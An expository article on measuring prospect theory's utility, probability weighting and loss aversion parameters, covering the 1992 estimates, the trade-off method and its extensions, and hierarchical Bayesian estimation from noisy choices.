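# Measuring prospect theory parameters: from the trade-off method to Bayesian estimation

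## What has to be measured, and why one answer cannot separate it

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, and *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised it into the cumulative version that researchers use today. It competes with expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, in which a person multiplies the utility (subjective worth) of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the largest sum. Prospect theory also multiplies and adds, but it treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, counts losses more than gains, and replaces each probability with a decision weight.

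To apply prospect theory to a person, a researcher has to put numbers on that person's utilities and weights, but can observe only their choices, such as a refusal to swap $40 in cash for a coin toss. The researcher must work back from those choices to the utilities and weights that could have produced them.

### The formula and its parts

Write (x, p; y) for a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise y. If both outcomes are gains and x is the larger, its value is

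w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(y).

If x is a gain and y a loss, its value is

w⁺(p)u(x) + w⁻(1 − p)u(y).

The formula for two losses is the same as for two gains, except that x is the larger loss and the weighting function is w⁻. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose utility equals the lottery's value.

The utility function u gives the value of each gain or loss, with u(0) = 0 at the reference point. Each additional $100 usually matters less than the one before, for losses as well as gains. On its own, this makes people cautious about gains (they prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100) and willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss. Utility is also steeper for losses, by a factor λ that measures loss aversion. The theory uses a high λ to explain why people turn down a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100.

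The weighting function w turns a stated probability into the weight it gets in the choice, with w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses. Small probabilities typically get too much weight, which helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Moderate and large ones get too little, so people tend to prefer a sure gain to a larger probable one. Together, utility and weighting lead people to avoid risk when gains are likely or losses are unlikely, and to take risks when gains are unlikely or losses are likely. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and found all four parts in 22 of their 25 subjects.

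When a gamble pays x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise, y gets the weight 1 − w(p), not w(1 − p). Psychologists used w(1 − p) for some thirty years before economists noticed the flaw, according to *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* (Wakker, 2025). For someone with linear utility and w(0.5) = 0.36, the old weights value a coin toss between $100 and $99 at 0.36 × 100 + 0.36 × 99, or about $72, so this person would accept $72 in cash in place of a gamble that pays at least $99. John Quiggin fixed this in 1982 by transforming the probability of getting x *or better*. The value of the gamble then rearranges to u(y) + w(p)(u(x) − u(y)). The person gets at least y whatever happens, so w(p) applies only to the extra utility of getting x.

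### The usual functional forms

Few experiments ask enough questions to trace a whole curve for each person, so researchers mostly assume a formula with one or two parameters. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates from 166 papers and counted the choices. For utility, 82% use the power family:

u(x) = x^α for gains, and u(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

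An exponent below 1 means diminishing sensitivity. The power form suits people whose certainty equivalents scale in proportion to the stakes. Readers can misread published values because many papers report 1 − α, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, instead of α. They can also misread λ, which is the ratio of the value of losing x to the value of gaining x only if α = β. Otherwise the ratio is λx^(β − α), which changes with the size of x and with the currency unit.

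For weighting, practice is more divided:

| Weighting function | Formula | Share of estimates (Imai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky-Kahneman | p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ) | 34.6% |
| Prelec, two parameters | exp(−(1/δ)(−ln p)^γ) | 27.0% |
| Linear in log-odds | δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ) | 24.5% |
| Prelec, one parameter | exp(−(−ln p)^γ) | 12.6% |

The parameter γ measures sensitivity to changes in probability. When γ = 1 (and δ = 1, if the function includes δ), decision weights equal probabilities. When γ is below 1, the weighting curve is steep near impossibility and certainty and flat in between, so the person hardly distinguishes a 40% chance from a 50% one. The parameter δ sets the curve's elevation. A high δ means optimism about gains and pessimism about losses.

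The Tversky-Kahneman function has only γ, so a change in its bend also moves the point where it crosses the line w(p) = p. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived the two Prelec forms from axioms about preferences. With one parameter the curve always crosses the line at 1/e, about 0.37, and γ is its slope there. (Prelec writes β for 1/δ, so a higher β means a *lower* curve.) The linear-in-log-odds function owes its name to the equation

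ln(w / (1 − w)) = γ ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln δ,

a straight line with slope γ and intercept ln δ. According to Imai and colleagues, only extreme probabilities can tell it apart from Prelec's two-parameter form, and experiments rarely include those.

### The 1992 estimates

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a lottery next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. The student then did the same with a second set of seven amounts, spaced more closely to narrow down the switching point. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected as the certainty equivalent. They fitted the power and Tversky-Kahneman functions to each student separately and found median values of α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains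 and 0.69 for losses.

Later work started from these numbers, but they are less reliable than their fame suggests. Tversky and Kahneman offered them as a compact description of the data and warned that estimating such a complex model is problematic. They gave no standard errors, and Imai and colleagues report that the data are no longer available. The value of λ is also based on only six problems that mixed gains with losses. The median student required a possible win of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the formula with the median parameters gives a required win of about $274.

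Imai and colleagues average over the whole literature and find exponents of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, a sensitivity of 0.68 and an elevation of 0.98. They leave out loss aversion. Utility is considerably more curved with these exponents than with 0.88.

### Two classical ways of measuring utility

Decision analysts were measuring utility long before 1992, mostly by two methods that assume expected utility. Wakker and Deneffe describe both in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. The analyst picks a top outcome M and fixes the scale by setting u(0) = 0 and u(M) = 1.

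In the certainty-equivalent method, the analyst offers the lottery (M, p; 0) and varies a sure amount until the person is indifferent between the two. That amount gets utility p. Analysts often use only even chances. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of M or nothing gets utility 0.5, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of that amount or nothing gets utility 0.25, and so on.

In the probability-equivalent method, the analyst keeps the sure amount y fixed and varies p until the person finds y exactly as good as (M, p; 0). The analyst again assigns y a utility of p.

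Both methods assume that u(y) = p. Under prospect theory, however, indifference means that u(y) = w(p), so the analyst records the right utility only if w(p) = p. The error can be large. On Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a sure $100 is as good as a 71% chance of $200. An analyst using probability equivalents would conclude that $100 has 71% of the utility of $200, but their power utility function gives 54%.

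The two methods also give different results. In one of Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 41 subjects imagined choosing between operations that would leave them different numbers of years to live. Certainty equivalents gave a utility of 0.5 for 15.2 years on average, while probability equivalents, from 20 of the subjects, gave a utility of 0.70 for about 17 years. The difference was in the same direction for money, but smaller.

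Probability weighting cannot fully explain this discrepancy. Suppose someone names $36 as the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $100. Asked later which chance of $100 is as good as $36, the same person should answer 50%, whatever the shape of u or w. Hershey and Schoemaker used linked questions of this kind to test consistency in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985). Wakker and Deneffe suspect that people asked for a probability pay more attention to probabilities, and so avoid the risky option. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (2001), Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker used prospect theory to derive corrections for both methods, which removed the discrepancy in their experiment. But these corrections require values for probability weights and loss aversion, which are among the quantities to be measured.

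### One answer, two explanations

In the 1992 experiment the median student valued an even chance of $100 or nothing at $36, well below the average payout of $50.

If the students weight probabilities linearly, then w(0.5) = 0.5 and 36^α = 0.5 × 100^α, which gives α = ln 0.5 / ln 0.36 = 0.68. Curved utility, u(x) = x^0.68, then accounts for the entire shortfall. If utility is linear instead, then 36 = w(0.5) × 100, so w(0.5) = 0.36 and the low weight accounts for the entire shortfall. Combinations of the two also fit, because any pair with w(0.5) = 0.36^α reproduces the answer, for instance α = 0.8 with a weight of 0.44.

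Economists long assumed that utility was curved, while psychologists preferred explanations based on probability weighting. In 1948, Preston and Baratta used probability weighting to explain the first experiment on risky choice. According to Wakker, economists commonly attributed this explanation to a lack of understanding. An answer of $36 could not have shown whether curved utility or probability weighting was responsible.

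A bigger prize doesn't help either. For an even chance of $200, both explanations predict $72, because both predictions scale with the stakes. The median answer was $76. Separating them takes a different kind of lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or $50. Curved utility predicts $74 for this lottery, and the low weight predicts 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 50 = $68, so someone offered $70 in cash instead would choose the lottery under the first explanation and the cash under the second. The median answer was $71, between the two predictions.

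The explanations' predictions differ much more when the probability changes. To make these predictions, the weighting explanation needs a whole curve, which one answer at p = 0.5 may not determine. In the linear-in-log-odds form, an answer of $36 with linear utility fixes δ at 0.56 but does not constrain γ, because the log-odds of 0.5 are zero. The Tversky-Kahneman function, however, passes through the required point when γ = 0.51. The table compares the median answers with the certainty equivalents implied by each explanation and by the 1992 medians, which combine mild curvature with weighting.

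| Lottery | Median answer | Curved utility only (α = 0.68) | Weighting only (γ = 0.51) | Both (α = 0.88, γ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | $36 | $36 | $36 | $37 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | $71 | $74 | $68 | $71 |
| 5% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | $14 | $1 | $15 | $10 |
| 95% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | $78 | $93 | $69 | $77 |

Curved utility alone fits the median answer badly at 5% and predicts too high an answer at 95%. With linear weights, matching the median answers would require an exponent of 1.52 at 5%, 0.68 at 50% and 0.21 at 95%, although the students and the $100 are the same. McCord and de Neufville, in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), listed the utility function's dependence on the probabilities in the questions among the drawbacks of the conventional methods. Weighting alone does better, though its prediction is $9 too low at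 95%. Combining curved utility and weighting comes closest overall, as expected, since Tversky and Kahneman estimated the combined model from answers that include these four.

Researchers can separate utility from probability weights in two ways. They can design the questions so that the weights cancel, as Wakker and Deneffe do in their trade-off method by comparing lotteries that all share one probability. Or they can vary outcomes and probabilities widely, assume a formula for each curve, and fit utility, weights and loss aversion jointly to all the answers.

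## Measuring utility and probability weights without assuming a formula

Most parameter-free elicitation is based on Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method. Researchers locate points on the utility function u and the probability weighting function w directly from indifferences, without assuming a formula for either curve. They draw conclusions only from pairs of comparisons.

### The trade-off method, step by step

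The analyst chooses a probability p, two reference outcomes r and R with r smaller than R, and a starting outcome x₀ at least as large as R. All are gains, and none of them changes during the procedure. The questions then form a chain:

1. Which x₁ makes (x₁, p; r) exactly as good as (x₀, p; R)?
2. Which x₂ makes (x₂, p; r) exactly as good as (x₁, p; R)?
3. Which x₃ makes (x₃, p; r) exactly as good as (x₂, p; R)? And so on.

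Each time, the person gives up the difference between R and r in one event and names the extra amount they need in the other event to make up for it. Under prospect theory, the first answer means that

w(p)u(x₁) + (1 − w(p))u(r) = w(p)u(x₀) + (1 − w(p))u(R),

which rearranges to

u(x₁) − u(x₀) = [(1 − w(p)) / w(p)] × [u(R) − u(r)].

The second answer gives the same expression for u(x₂) − u(x₁). The right-hand side contains an unknown weight, but nothing in it changes from question to question, so every step has the same size in utility. The outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on therefore form a standard sequence, a series of outcomes separated by equal steps of utility. If the analyst sets u(x₀) = 0 and u(xₙ) = 1, then u(xⱼ) = j/n. (This scale starts at x₀ instead of at the reference point, which makes no difference as long as all the outcomes are gains.)

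Suppose two people both have u(x) = √x, but one gives p a weight of 1/2 and the other gives it 1/3. With r = $36, R = $64 and x₀ = $100, the first person answers $144, $196, $256 and $324, and the second answers $196, $324, $484 and $676. The second person wants much more compensation, but the square roots of both people's answers rise in equal steps, of 2 for the first person and 4 for the second, so an analyst would find the same curve for both.

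The weights cancel only if every x gets the same weight. First, the x must be the better outcome in every lottery or the worse outcome in every lottery. If R were larger than x₀ but smaller than x₁, then x₀ would be the worse outcome of its lottery and get weight 1 − w(1 − p), while x₁ would be the better outcome and get w(p). The analyst prevents this by keeping both reference outcomes below the whole sequence, or both above it. Second, the x's must all be gains or all be losses, because w⁺ and w⁻ can differ.

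The value of w(p) never matters, so p doesn't have to be a known number. The analyst can replace it with an event, such as the success of an operation or the victory of a candidate, or even with the word "probably", as long as the person gives it the same weight in every question. For the same reason, a constant bias doesn't affect the results. People who have to name an amount tend to pay too much attention to amounts, but the steps remain equal if they do so equally in every question.

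The technique also works under different theories, and Wakker built his 2010 textbook, *Prospect Theory: For Risk and Ambiguity*, around this fact. He measures utility by trade-offs first under expected utility (section 4.5), then under rank-dependent utility, which adds probability weighting but no reference point (6.5), and then under prospect theory (9.4.2). He does the same for ambiguity, where people do not know the probabilities (10.5.2 and 12.3). An appendix compares this kind of measurement with fitting parametric formulas.

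### The 1996 experiments

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method in experiments on life duration and money. For the choices between operations, 54 students and medical residents imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which. The sequence started at x₀ = 6 years, with reference outcomes of 2 and 5 years. Wakker and Deneffe dropped nine people whose answers were missing, incomplete or inconsistent. They dropped four more because no number of years was large enough to make them indifferent between the two operations in the last question, which left 41.

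In the money experiment, 42 researchers and students chose between investments whose returns depended on an election abroad. Wakker and Deneffe analysed the answers of 36: 13 finance researchers from Mannheim and 23 economics students from Maastricht. The students' amounts were in thousands of guilders, each thousand worth about $570. Their average answers were:

| Outcome (thousand guilders) | 100 | 307 | 540 | 822 | 1,133 |
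|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Distance from the previous outcome | | 207 | 233 | 282 | 311 |

Each further quarter of utility takes more money than the one before, so utility is concave. This measurement assumes no formula, but readers who want an exponent can fit one afterwards. A power function with α of about 0.72, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives the three middle outcomes utilities of 0.26, 0.50 and 0.75. This is far from linear and close to the average exponent of 0.67 that Imai and colleagues found in the literature. Individual students differed from the averages, however, and four of the 23 gave equal steps throughout, as linear utility implies.

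The same subjects then answered certainty-equivalent questions, and most (all but one in the money experiment) also answered probability-equivalent questions. The first two rows of the next table show how far along the range from x₀ to x₄ utility reaches 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 under each method. Lower numbers mean more concave utility. The last row shows the probability equivalents of x₁, x₂ and x₃, which would be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 if expected utility held.

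| Method | Life duration | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 0.23, 0.46, 0.70 | 0.24, 0.48, 0.73 |
| Certainty equivalent | 0.18, 0.39, 0.63 | 0.22, 0.46, 0.70 |
| Probability equivalent | 0.54, 0.70, 0.88 | 0.36, 0.56, 0.79 |

Probability equivalents imply the most concave utility in both experiments. Certainty equivalents imply more concave utility than trade-offs for years of life, but for money the difference is small and not significant. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that utility for money and utility for years of life have similar curvature, and that people deviate more from expected utility when their own survival is at stake. An analyst who assumed expected utility and used certainty equivalents would instead conclude that utility is more curved for years than for money.

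The trade-off questions always came first and, unlike the other questions, gave no exact probabilities. The order or the vague probabilities may therefore explain part of the difference between methods. With samples of 41 and 36, a non-significant difference in curvature is only weak evidence that the curvature is the same.

### From utility to probability weights

Once the analyst has a standard sequence, the weights need only one more question each. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, added this second stage. He offered xⱼ for sure against the lottery (xₙ, pⱼ; x₀) and looked for the probability pⱼ at which the person is indifferent. Since u(x₀) = 0 and u(xₙ) = 1, the lottery is worth exactly w(pⱼ), and therefore

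w(pⱼ) = u(xⱼ) = j/n.

This is the old probability-equivalent question put to a new use: Abdellaoui already had the utility and worked out the weight.

The 1996 money experiment happened to include the questions needed to measure probability weights. The average probability equivalents for x₁, x₂ and x₃ were 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79, so under prospect theory w(0.36) = 1/4, w(0.56) = 1/2 and w(0.79) = 3/4. Each weight is below its probability. These weights are only an illustration, not a result from Wakker and Deneffe, who used the answers to test expected utility. If people focus more on probabilities when they have to name one, that also distorts the weights, because this stage has no second question to cancel the effect.

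Abdellaoui measured utility and probability weights for gains and for losses, deriving each indifference from a series of choices instead of asking participants to state a number. He found concave utility for gains and convex utility for losses. A given change in probability had more effect near 0 or 1 than in the middle of the scale, in agreement with earlier parametric estimates. The weighting function was higher for losses than for gains. A probability of 0.53 received a weight of one half for losses, compared with 0.65 for gains.

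Bleichrodt and Pinto published a parameter-free measurement for medical decisions in the same year, and also found that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Both procedures use about half of their questions to measure utility. van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009), in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes towards Risk and Ambiguity*, need only two steps of a standard sequence, x₀, x₁ and x₂. They first find the probability q that makes (x₂, q; x₀) as good as x₁ for sure. As x₁ lies halfway between the other two in utility, w(q) = 1/2. To find the probability with weight 1/4, they offer a lottery that pays x₁ with probability q and otherwise x₀, and look for the probability s that makes (x₂, s; x₀) as good. On a scale from u(x₀) = 0 to u(x₂) = 1, the first lottery is worth w(q) × 1/2 = 1/4, so w(s) = 1/4. Further questions of this kind find the probability whose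 weight is midway between any two known weights. With n indifferences, the researcher gets n − 2 points on the weighting function, compared with (n − 1)/2 under the two older procedures.

Their results for known probabilities departed from the usual pattern, because the 64 students in Amsterdam underweighted even small probabilities. The median probabilities that received weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 were 0.29, 0.43, 0.62, 0.82 and 0.91. For 62.5% of the students, the weighting curve was mainly convex, getting steeper as the probability rose. Fitting Prelec's two-parameter function gave a median γ of 1.15 and a median β of 1.58, which corresponds to δ = 0.63. A second group, of 41 students in Tilburg, faced bets on the temperature in Eindhoven and showed the usual pattern, overweighting subjective probabilities below about 0.3 and underweighting those above it.

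van de Kuilen and Wakker still believe that overweighting of small probabilities is the prevailing pattern, and they count some 50 studies in which most people showed it. They suggest, after the fact, that keeping the outcomes fixed made their subjects more sensitive to the probabilities. Whatever the reason, doing without a formula does not guarantee one answer about the shape of w. The type of question matters too.

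### Linking gains to losses

A standard sequence of gains fixes the utility of gains up to an arbitrary unit, and a sequence of losses does the same for losses. Loss aversion is about the size of one unit relative to the other, so the two sequences cannot reveal it. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, found a way to connect them, in four steps:

1. Use short standard sequences to find the probabilities with a weight of one half, separately for gains and for losses.
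2. Set the utility of a loss of 100,000 French francs to −1. Use the probability for losses to find the sure loss with utility −0.5, then the one with utility −0.25, and so on.
3. Take the loss L with utility −0.25. Find a larger loss ℓ such that L is as good as an even chance of ℓ or nothing. Find a gain g such that an even chance of g or ℓ is as good as nothing. Finally, find the sure gain G that is as good as an even chance of g or nothing.
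4. Use the probability for gains to divide the range between 0 and G in the same way.

The third step connects the utility of gains to the utility of losses. Its first indifference means that w⁻(0.5)u(ℓ) = −0.25, and the second that w⁺(0.5)u(g) = 0.25. The third means that u(G) = w⁺(0.5)u(g), so u(G) = 0.25. We can therefore conclude that G is exactly as good as L is bad without knowing either weight.

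The subjects were 48 economics students in France, who made hypothetical choices in personal interviews. A probability of about 0.6 had a weight of one half for both gains and losses. Power functions fitted to the median answers had exponents of 0.75 for gains and 0.74 for losses. A gain had to be about 1.93 times as large as a loss to have the same utility in absolute terms. This is a ratio of amounts of money, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with λ, which is a ratio of utilities. With an exponent of 0.75, 1.93 times the money gives about 1.64 times the utility.

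Even the ratio of utilities is not the only candidate for λ, because researchers disagree about what loss aversion is. Abdellaoui and colleagues applied five definitions to the same answers, with some allowance for error:

| Coefficient of loss aversion | Median | Loss averse | Gain seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of losing x relative to gaining x | 1.69 | 39 of 48 | 8 |
| Slope of utility at −x relative to x | 1.48 | 30 | 6 |
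| Slope just below zero relative to just above | 2.54 | 35 | 12 |
| Lowest utility per franc lost relative to highest per franc gained | 0.74 | 15 | 2 |
| Lowest slope for losses relative to highest for gains | 0.43 | 13 | 1 |

The last two definitions are so strict that they leave most people unclassified. The slope at zero has the theoretical advantage of separating loss aversion from the curvature of utility, but it depends on the smallest amounts and varies widely, with the middle half of the students ranging from 0.98 to 6.04. Published values of λ may not be comparable, because they can be based on different definitions.

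The method failed one check. If a gain and a loss have equal and opposite utilities, the probability of winning that makes people indifferent between the gamble and getting nothing should not depend on the size of the amounts. The median probability was 0.52 for the smallest pair tested and 0.64 for the largest, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the probabilities were equal. The students were warier of large mixed gambles, relative to small ones, than their measured utilities imply. The method passed a second check, in which the equal utility steps from the short standard sequences were consistent with the utilities measured later.

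### Errors, shortcuts and incentives

The weakness of chained questions is that errors carry forward. A person who names too high an x₁ starts the next question from the wrong value. If the errors are independent and equally large, their variances add up, so the typical error in xⱼ grows with the square root of j. Wakker and Deneffe point out that it is three times as large at the ninth step as at the first. The widths of the steps, which reveal curvature, are less affected because each contains mainly its own error.

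Researchers can limit error propagation by using short chains and by measuring important values twice, as van de Kuilen and Wakker did with x₁ and x₂. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, Bleichrodt and Pinto examined the effect of error propagation in detail and found it negligible, as did a later study with similar methods. Wakker and Deneffe also recommend repeating the sequence with different reference outcomes. The analyst chooses a new pair that balances x₀ against x₁, then checks whether the same pair balances x₁ against x₂. The analyst can trace an inconsistent answer to a particular question and discuss it with the person, whereas estimates from a fitted formula are not directly linked to particular questions.

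A lazy respondent can add the same amount each time. In the 1996 experiments, 16 of the 81 subjects did this. Some of them may have had linear utility, but their answers cannot show which ones. Changing the reference outcomes does not help, because someone who always adds a constant will pass that test as well. But certainty-equivalent questions have a comparable shortcut, calculating the expected value, and 20 subjects gave answers that fit it.

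Paying subjects can also give them a reason to lie early in the chain, a problem that Glenn Harrison described in 1986 and Wakker discusses in section 4.13 of his book. If the experimenter plays out one randomly chosen question for real money, a subject can gain by overstating x₁, because x₁ becomes one of the prizes offered in the next question. The 1996 and 2007 experiments avoided this problem only because their stakes were hypothetical, so their subjects also had no financial reason to answer carefully.

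van de Kuilen and Wakker did pay for one choice of one participant in each session, and argue that strategic answers were unlikely. Participants made a series of choices that narrowed down the indifference value, and the computer took the midpoint of the last interval. They never saw that value before it turned up in a later question, and to profit from the chain they would have had to work out how it operated. Asked afterwards how they had chosen, none showed any awareness of it. This is reassuring about students who meet the method once, for 20 minutes. It says less about people with experience or with more money at stake.

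Some newer procedures still base questions on earlier answers. One is the adaptive procedure that Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues developed in *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, which captured respondents' choices more precisely than alternative procedures and standard functional forms, and predicted new choices better. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2008), in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*, dropped this dependence. They ask for the certainty equivalents of several lotteries that all have the same probability, and estimate that probability's weight together with the exponent of a power utility function. One more question, about a gain and a loss, gives λ. The whole measurement takes 10 to 12 indifferences and about 15 minutes, and no error passes from one question to the next. However, the researcher has to assume a formula for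 utility, but not for the weighting function.

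## Fitting parameters to noisy choices with hierarchical Bayesian models

Researchers can give everyone the same fixed set of questions instead of chaining them, and fit a formula for each curve to all the answers at once. The questions are usually choices between two options. People do not always answer the same question the same way, so the model must also describe how often they depart from their own preferences.

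### From choices to a likelihood

The procedure starts with lotteries in which outcomes and probabilities vary separately. If large prizes always came with small probabilities, curved utility could be mistaken for probability weighting. Balcombe and Fraser (2025), in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, add two principles. People with different preferences should be likely to answer a question differently, and no answer should be predictable from another. By this standard, up to 40% of the pairs in one earlier lottery set were redundant. One of their own questions is a choice between £12 for sure and a lottery with a 65% chance of £20, a 10% chance of £16 and a 25% chance of nothing.

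The next step is to choose the functional forms. Power utility and a two-parameter weighting function give seven parameters if the weights for gains and losses can differ: α, β, λ, and a separate γ and δ for each.

Prospect theory only ranks the options, so the researcher adds a choice rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(V(A) − V(B)))).

If the two options have the same value, the person picks each half the time. The larger the difference in value, the more often they pick the higher-valued one. The eighth parameter, φ, measures how consistently they do so. At φ = 0 they pick each option half the time regardless of value, and at a very high φ they almost never pick the lower-valued one.

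The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability they give to the choices the person actually made. If the model gives three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, their likelihood is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336. (Software adds logarithms instead, because the product of a hundred probabilities is tiny.)

### Why fit people together

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. With only a few choices from one person, the estimates can be extreme. For someone with linear utility, a weight of 0.5 for each side of a coin toss and φ = 0.4, the probability of refusing a toss that would win them $20 or lose them $10 is 50% if λ = 2, 88% if λ = 3 and 98% if λ = 4. If the person refuses every mixed lottery in the experiment, the likelihood keeps rising with λ, and the search stops only at whatever limit the software imposes.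 The estimate of φ also grows without limit when some set of values predicts every choice correctly. A single different answer could bring either estimate back to an ordinary value.

A hierarchical model uses the rest of the group to rule out such extremes. Each person i has their own parameters θᵢ, which come from a group distribution, for example a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The researcher doesn't know μ and σ either, and gives them prior distributions, which describe how plausible each value is before the data come in. Bayes' rule combines everything into a joint posterior distribution:

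p(all θᵢ, μ, σ | choices) ∝ p(μ, σ) × the product over people of [p(choices of i | θᵢ) × p(θᵢ | μ, σ)].

This distribution has no neat formula, so a computer simulates it by drawing combinations of values in proportion to their posterior probability. Balcombe and Fraser ran eight separate simulations, called chains, let each settle for 2,000 steps and then kept 1,250 combinations from each, for a total of 10,000. Each combination has values for the group and for all 143 people. The average of one person's λ over the combinations is that person's estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain it is. If the chains give different results, they have not run for long enough. *Bayesian Estimation of Decision Models*, a book-length tutorial, teaches the programming in R and Stan.

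The group distribution pulls each estimate towards the group mean. If we treat μ and σ as known and all the distributions as normal, a person whose own data give an estimate x with standard error s ends up at

μ + [σ² / (σ² + s²)] × (x − μ).

Suppose the group has a mean λ of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and one person's own estimate is 4. With a standard error of 1, the fraction in brackets is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and the estimate shrinks to 2.4. With a standard error of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8, and the estimate shrinks only to 3.6. Shrinkage reduces the average error over the group, but someone whose λ really is 4 will get an estimate that is too low.

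Pooling can also be done with maximum likelihood instead of Bayesian estimation, as Murphy and ten Brincke do in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*.

### Loss aversion without λ

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, compared the hierarchical method with fitting each person separately. They simulated choices from known parameters, checked how well each method recovered them, and then applied the hierarchical method to real data. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, report that the hierarchical method recovered the parameters "somewhat more accurately" than maximum likelihood and that its estimates varied less. But all the simulated people had the same parameter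 values, which is the most favourable case for a method that pulls individual estimates together. The hierarchical fits also gave a lower φ and a higher λ than the individual fits. Scheibehenne and Pachur, who used different data and a different weighting function, also found a lower φ but a lower λ, so pooling does not always shift estimates of loss aversion in the same direction.

The more important result is about λ itself. Nilsson and colleagues found that the model tends to underestimate λ when α and β can differ, and that it can produce loss aversion without any help from λ. Their own estimate from the real data was below 1, according to Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues, in *Estimating Parametric Loss Aversion with Prospect Theory*. (Nilsson and colleagues' article has an erratum, which anyone reusing its equations or estimates should check.)

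The reason is that a loss of x counts λx^(β − α) times as much as a gain of x. With α = 0.7, β = 0.9 and λ = 1, a $50 loss counts 50^0.2 = 2.2 times as much as a $50 gain. Someone with these parameters is loss averse at $50, but a reader who looked only at λ would conclude otherwise. An error of 0.1 in β − α is easy to make, and if most losses in the experiment are around $50, λ has to change by about a third to compensate.

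For the same reason, λ depends on the monetary unit. Suppose α = 0.8, β = 0.9 and λ = 2 with amounts in dollars. An amount of x dollars is y = 100x cents, so a gain is worth (y/100)^0.8 and a loss −2(y/100)^0.9. Multiplying all utilities by 100^0.8 and dividing φ by the same factor changes no preference, and the utilities become y^0.8 for gains and −2 × 100^(−0.1) × y^0.9 for losses. In cents, therefore, λ is 2 × 0.631 = 1.26, even though the person's choices and the model's predictions are the same.

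### A more flexible model

Balcombe and Fraser gave 143 students 100 choices each between a sure amount and a lottery. Of these choices, 21 involved only gains, 26 only losses and 53 both. One student in five played a choice for real money. The priors for the main parameters were centred on 1, the value for someone who maximises expected value, and the prior for λ put half its probability below 1.

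They allowed φ to differ between gains, losses and mixed lotteries, and then added flexibility in three stages. The first multiplies power utility by a factor that approaches 1 as amounts grow, so that a person can seek risk when stakes are small and avoid it when they are larger. The second lets sure amounts count for more or less than their utility. The third does the same for lotteries with only one non-zero outcome. The table gives the group means, with money in pounds. WAIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and a negative change is an improvement.

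| Model | α | β | λ | Change in WAIC (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power utility | 0.835 | 1.130 | 0.484 | |
| + flexible utility for small amounts | 0.722 | 1.084 | 0.393 | −32 (14) |
| + effect of sure amounts | 0.722 | 0.985 | 0.547 | −77 (18) |
| + effect of simpler lotteries | 0.742 | 0.982 | 0.575 | −11 (16) |

Sure amounts matter most. In the last model, a sure loss counts for about 15% less than its utility implies, so people accept sure losses more often than utility alone would predict. The simpler models can account for this only by raising β above 1, which implies that people are averse to risk when they face losses, contrary to prospect theory's usual prediction. With a separate parameter for sure losses, β falls to about 1.

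Because β exceeds α by 0.24, losses weigh more heavily relative to equal gains as the amounts grow, so a λ of 0.575 does not rule out loss aversion. Leaving aside the adjustment for small amounts, a loss and a gain count equally at £10, and at £50 the loss counts 1.47 times as much. The value of λ also depends on the unit of money, and would be 0.19 if the amounts were in pence.

Choices about gains were the most predictable, with a φ of 0.79 compared with 0.48 for losses and 0.60 for mixed lotteries. Balcombe and Fraser suggest that people find gains easier to think about. But the gap between gains and mixed lotteries is small relative to their posterior standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10.

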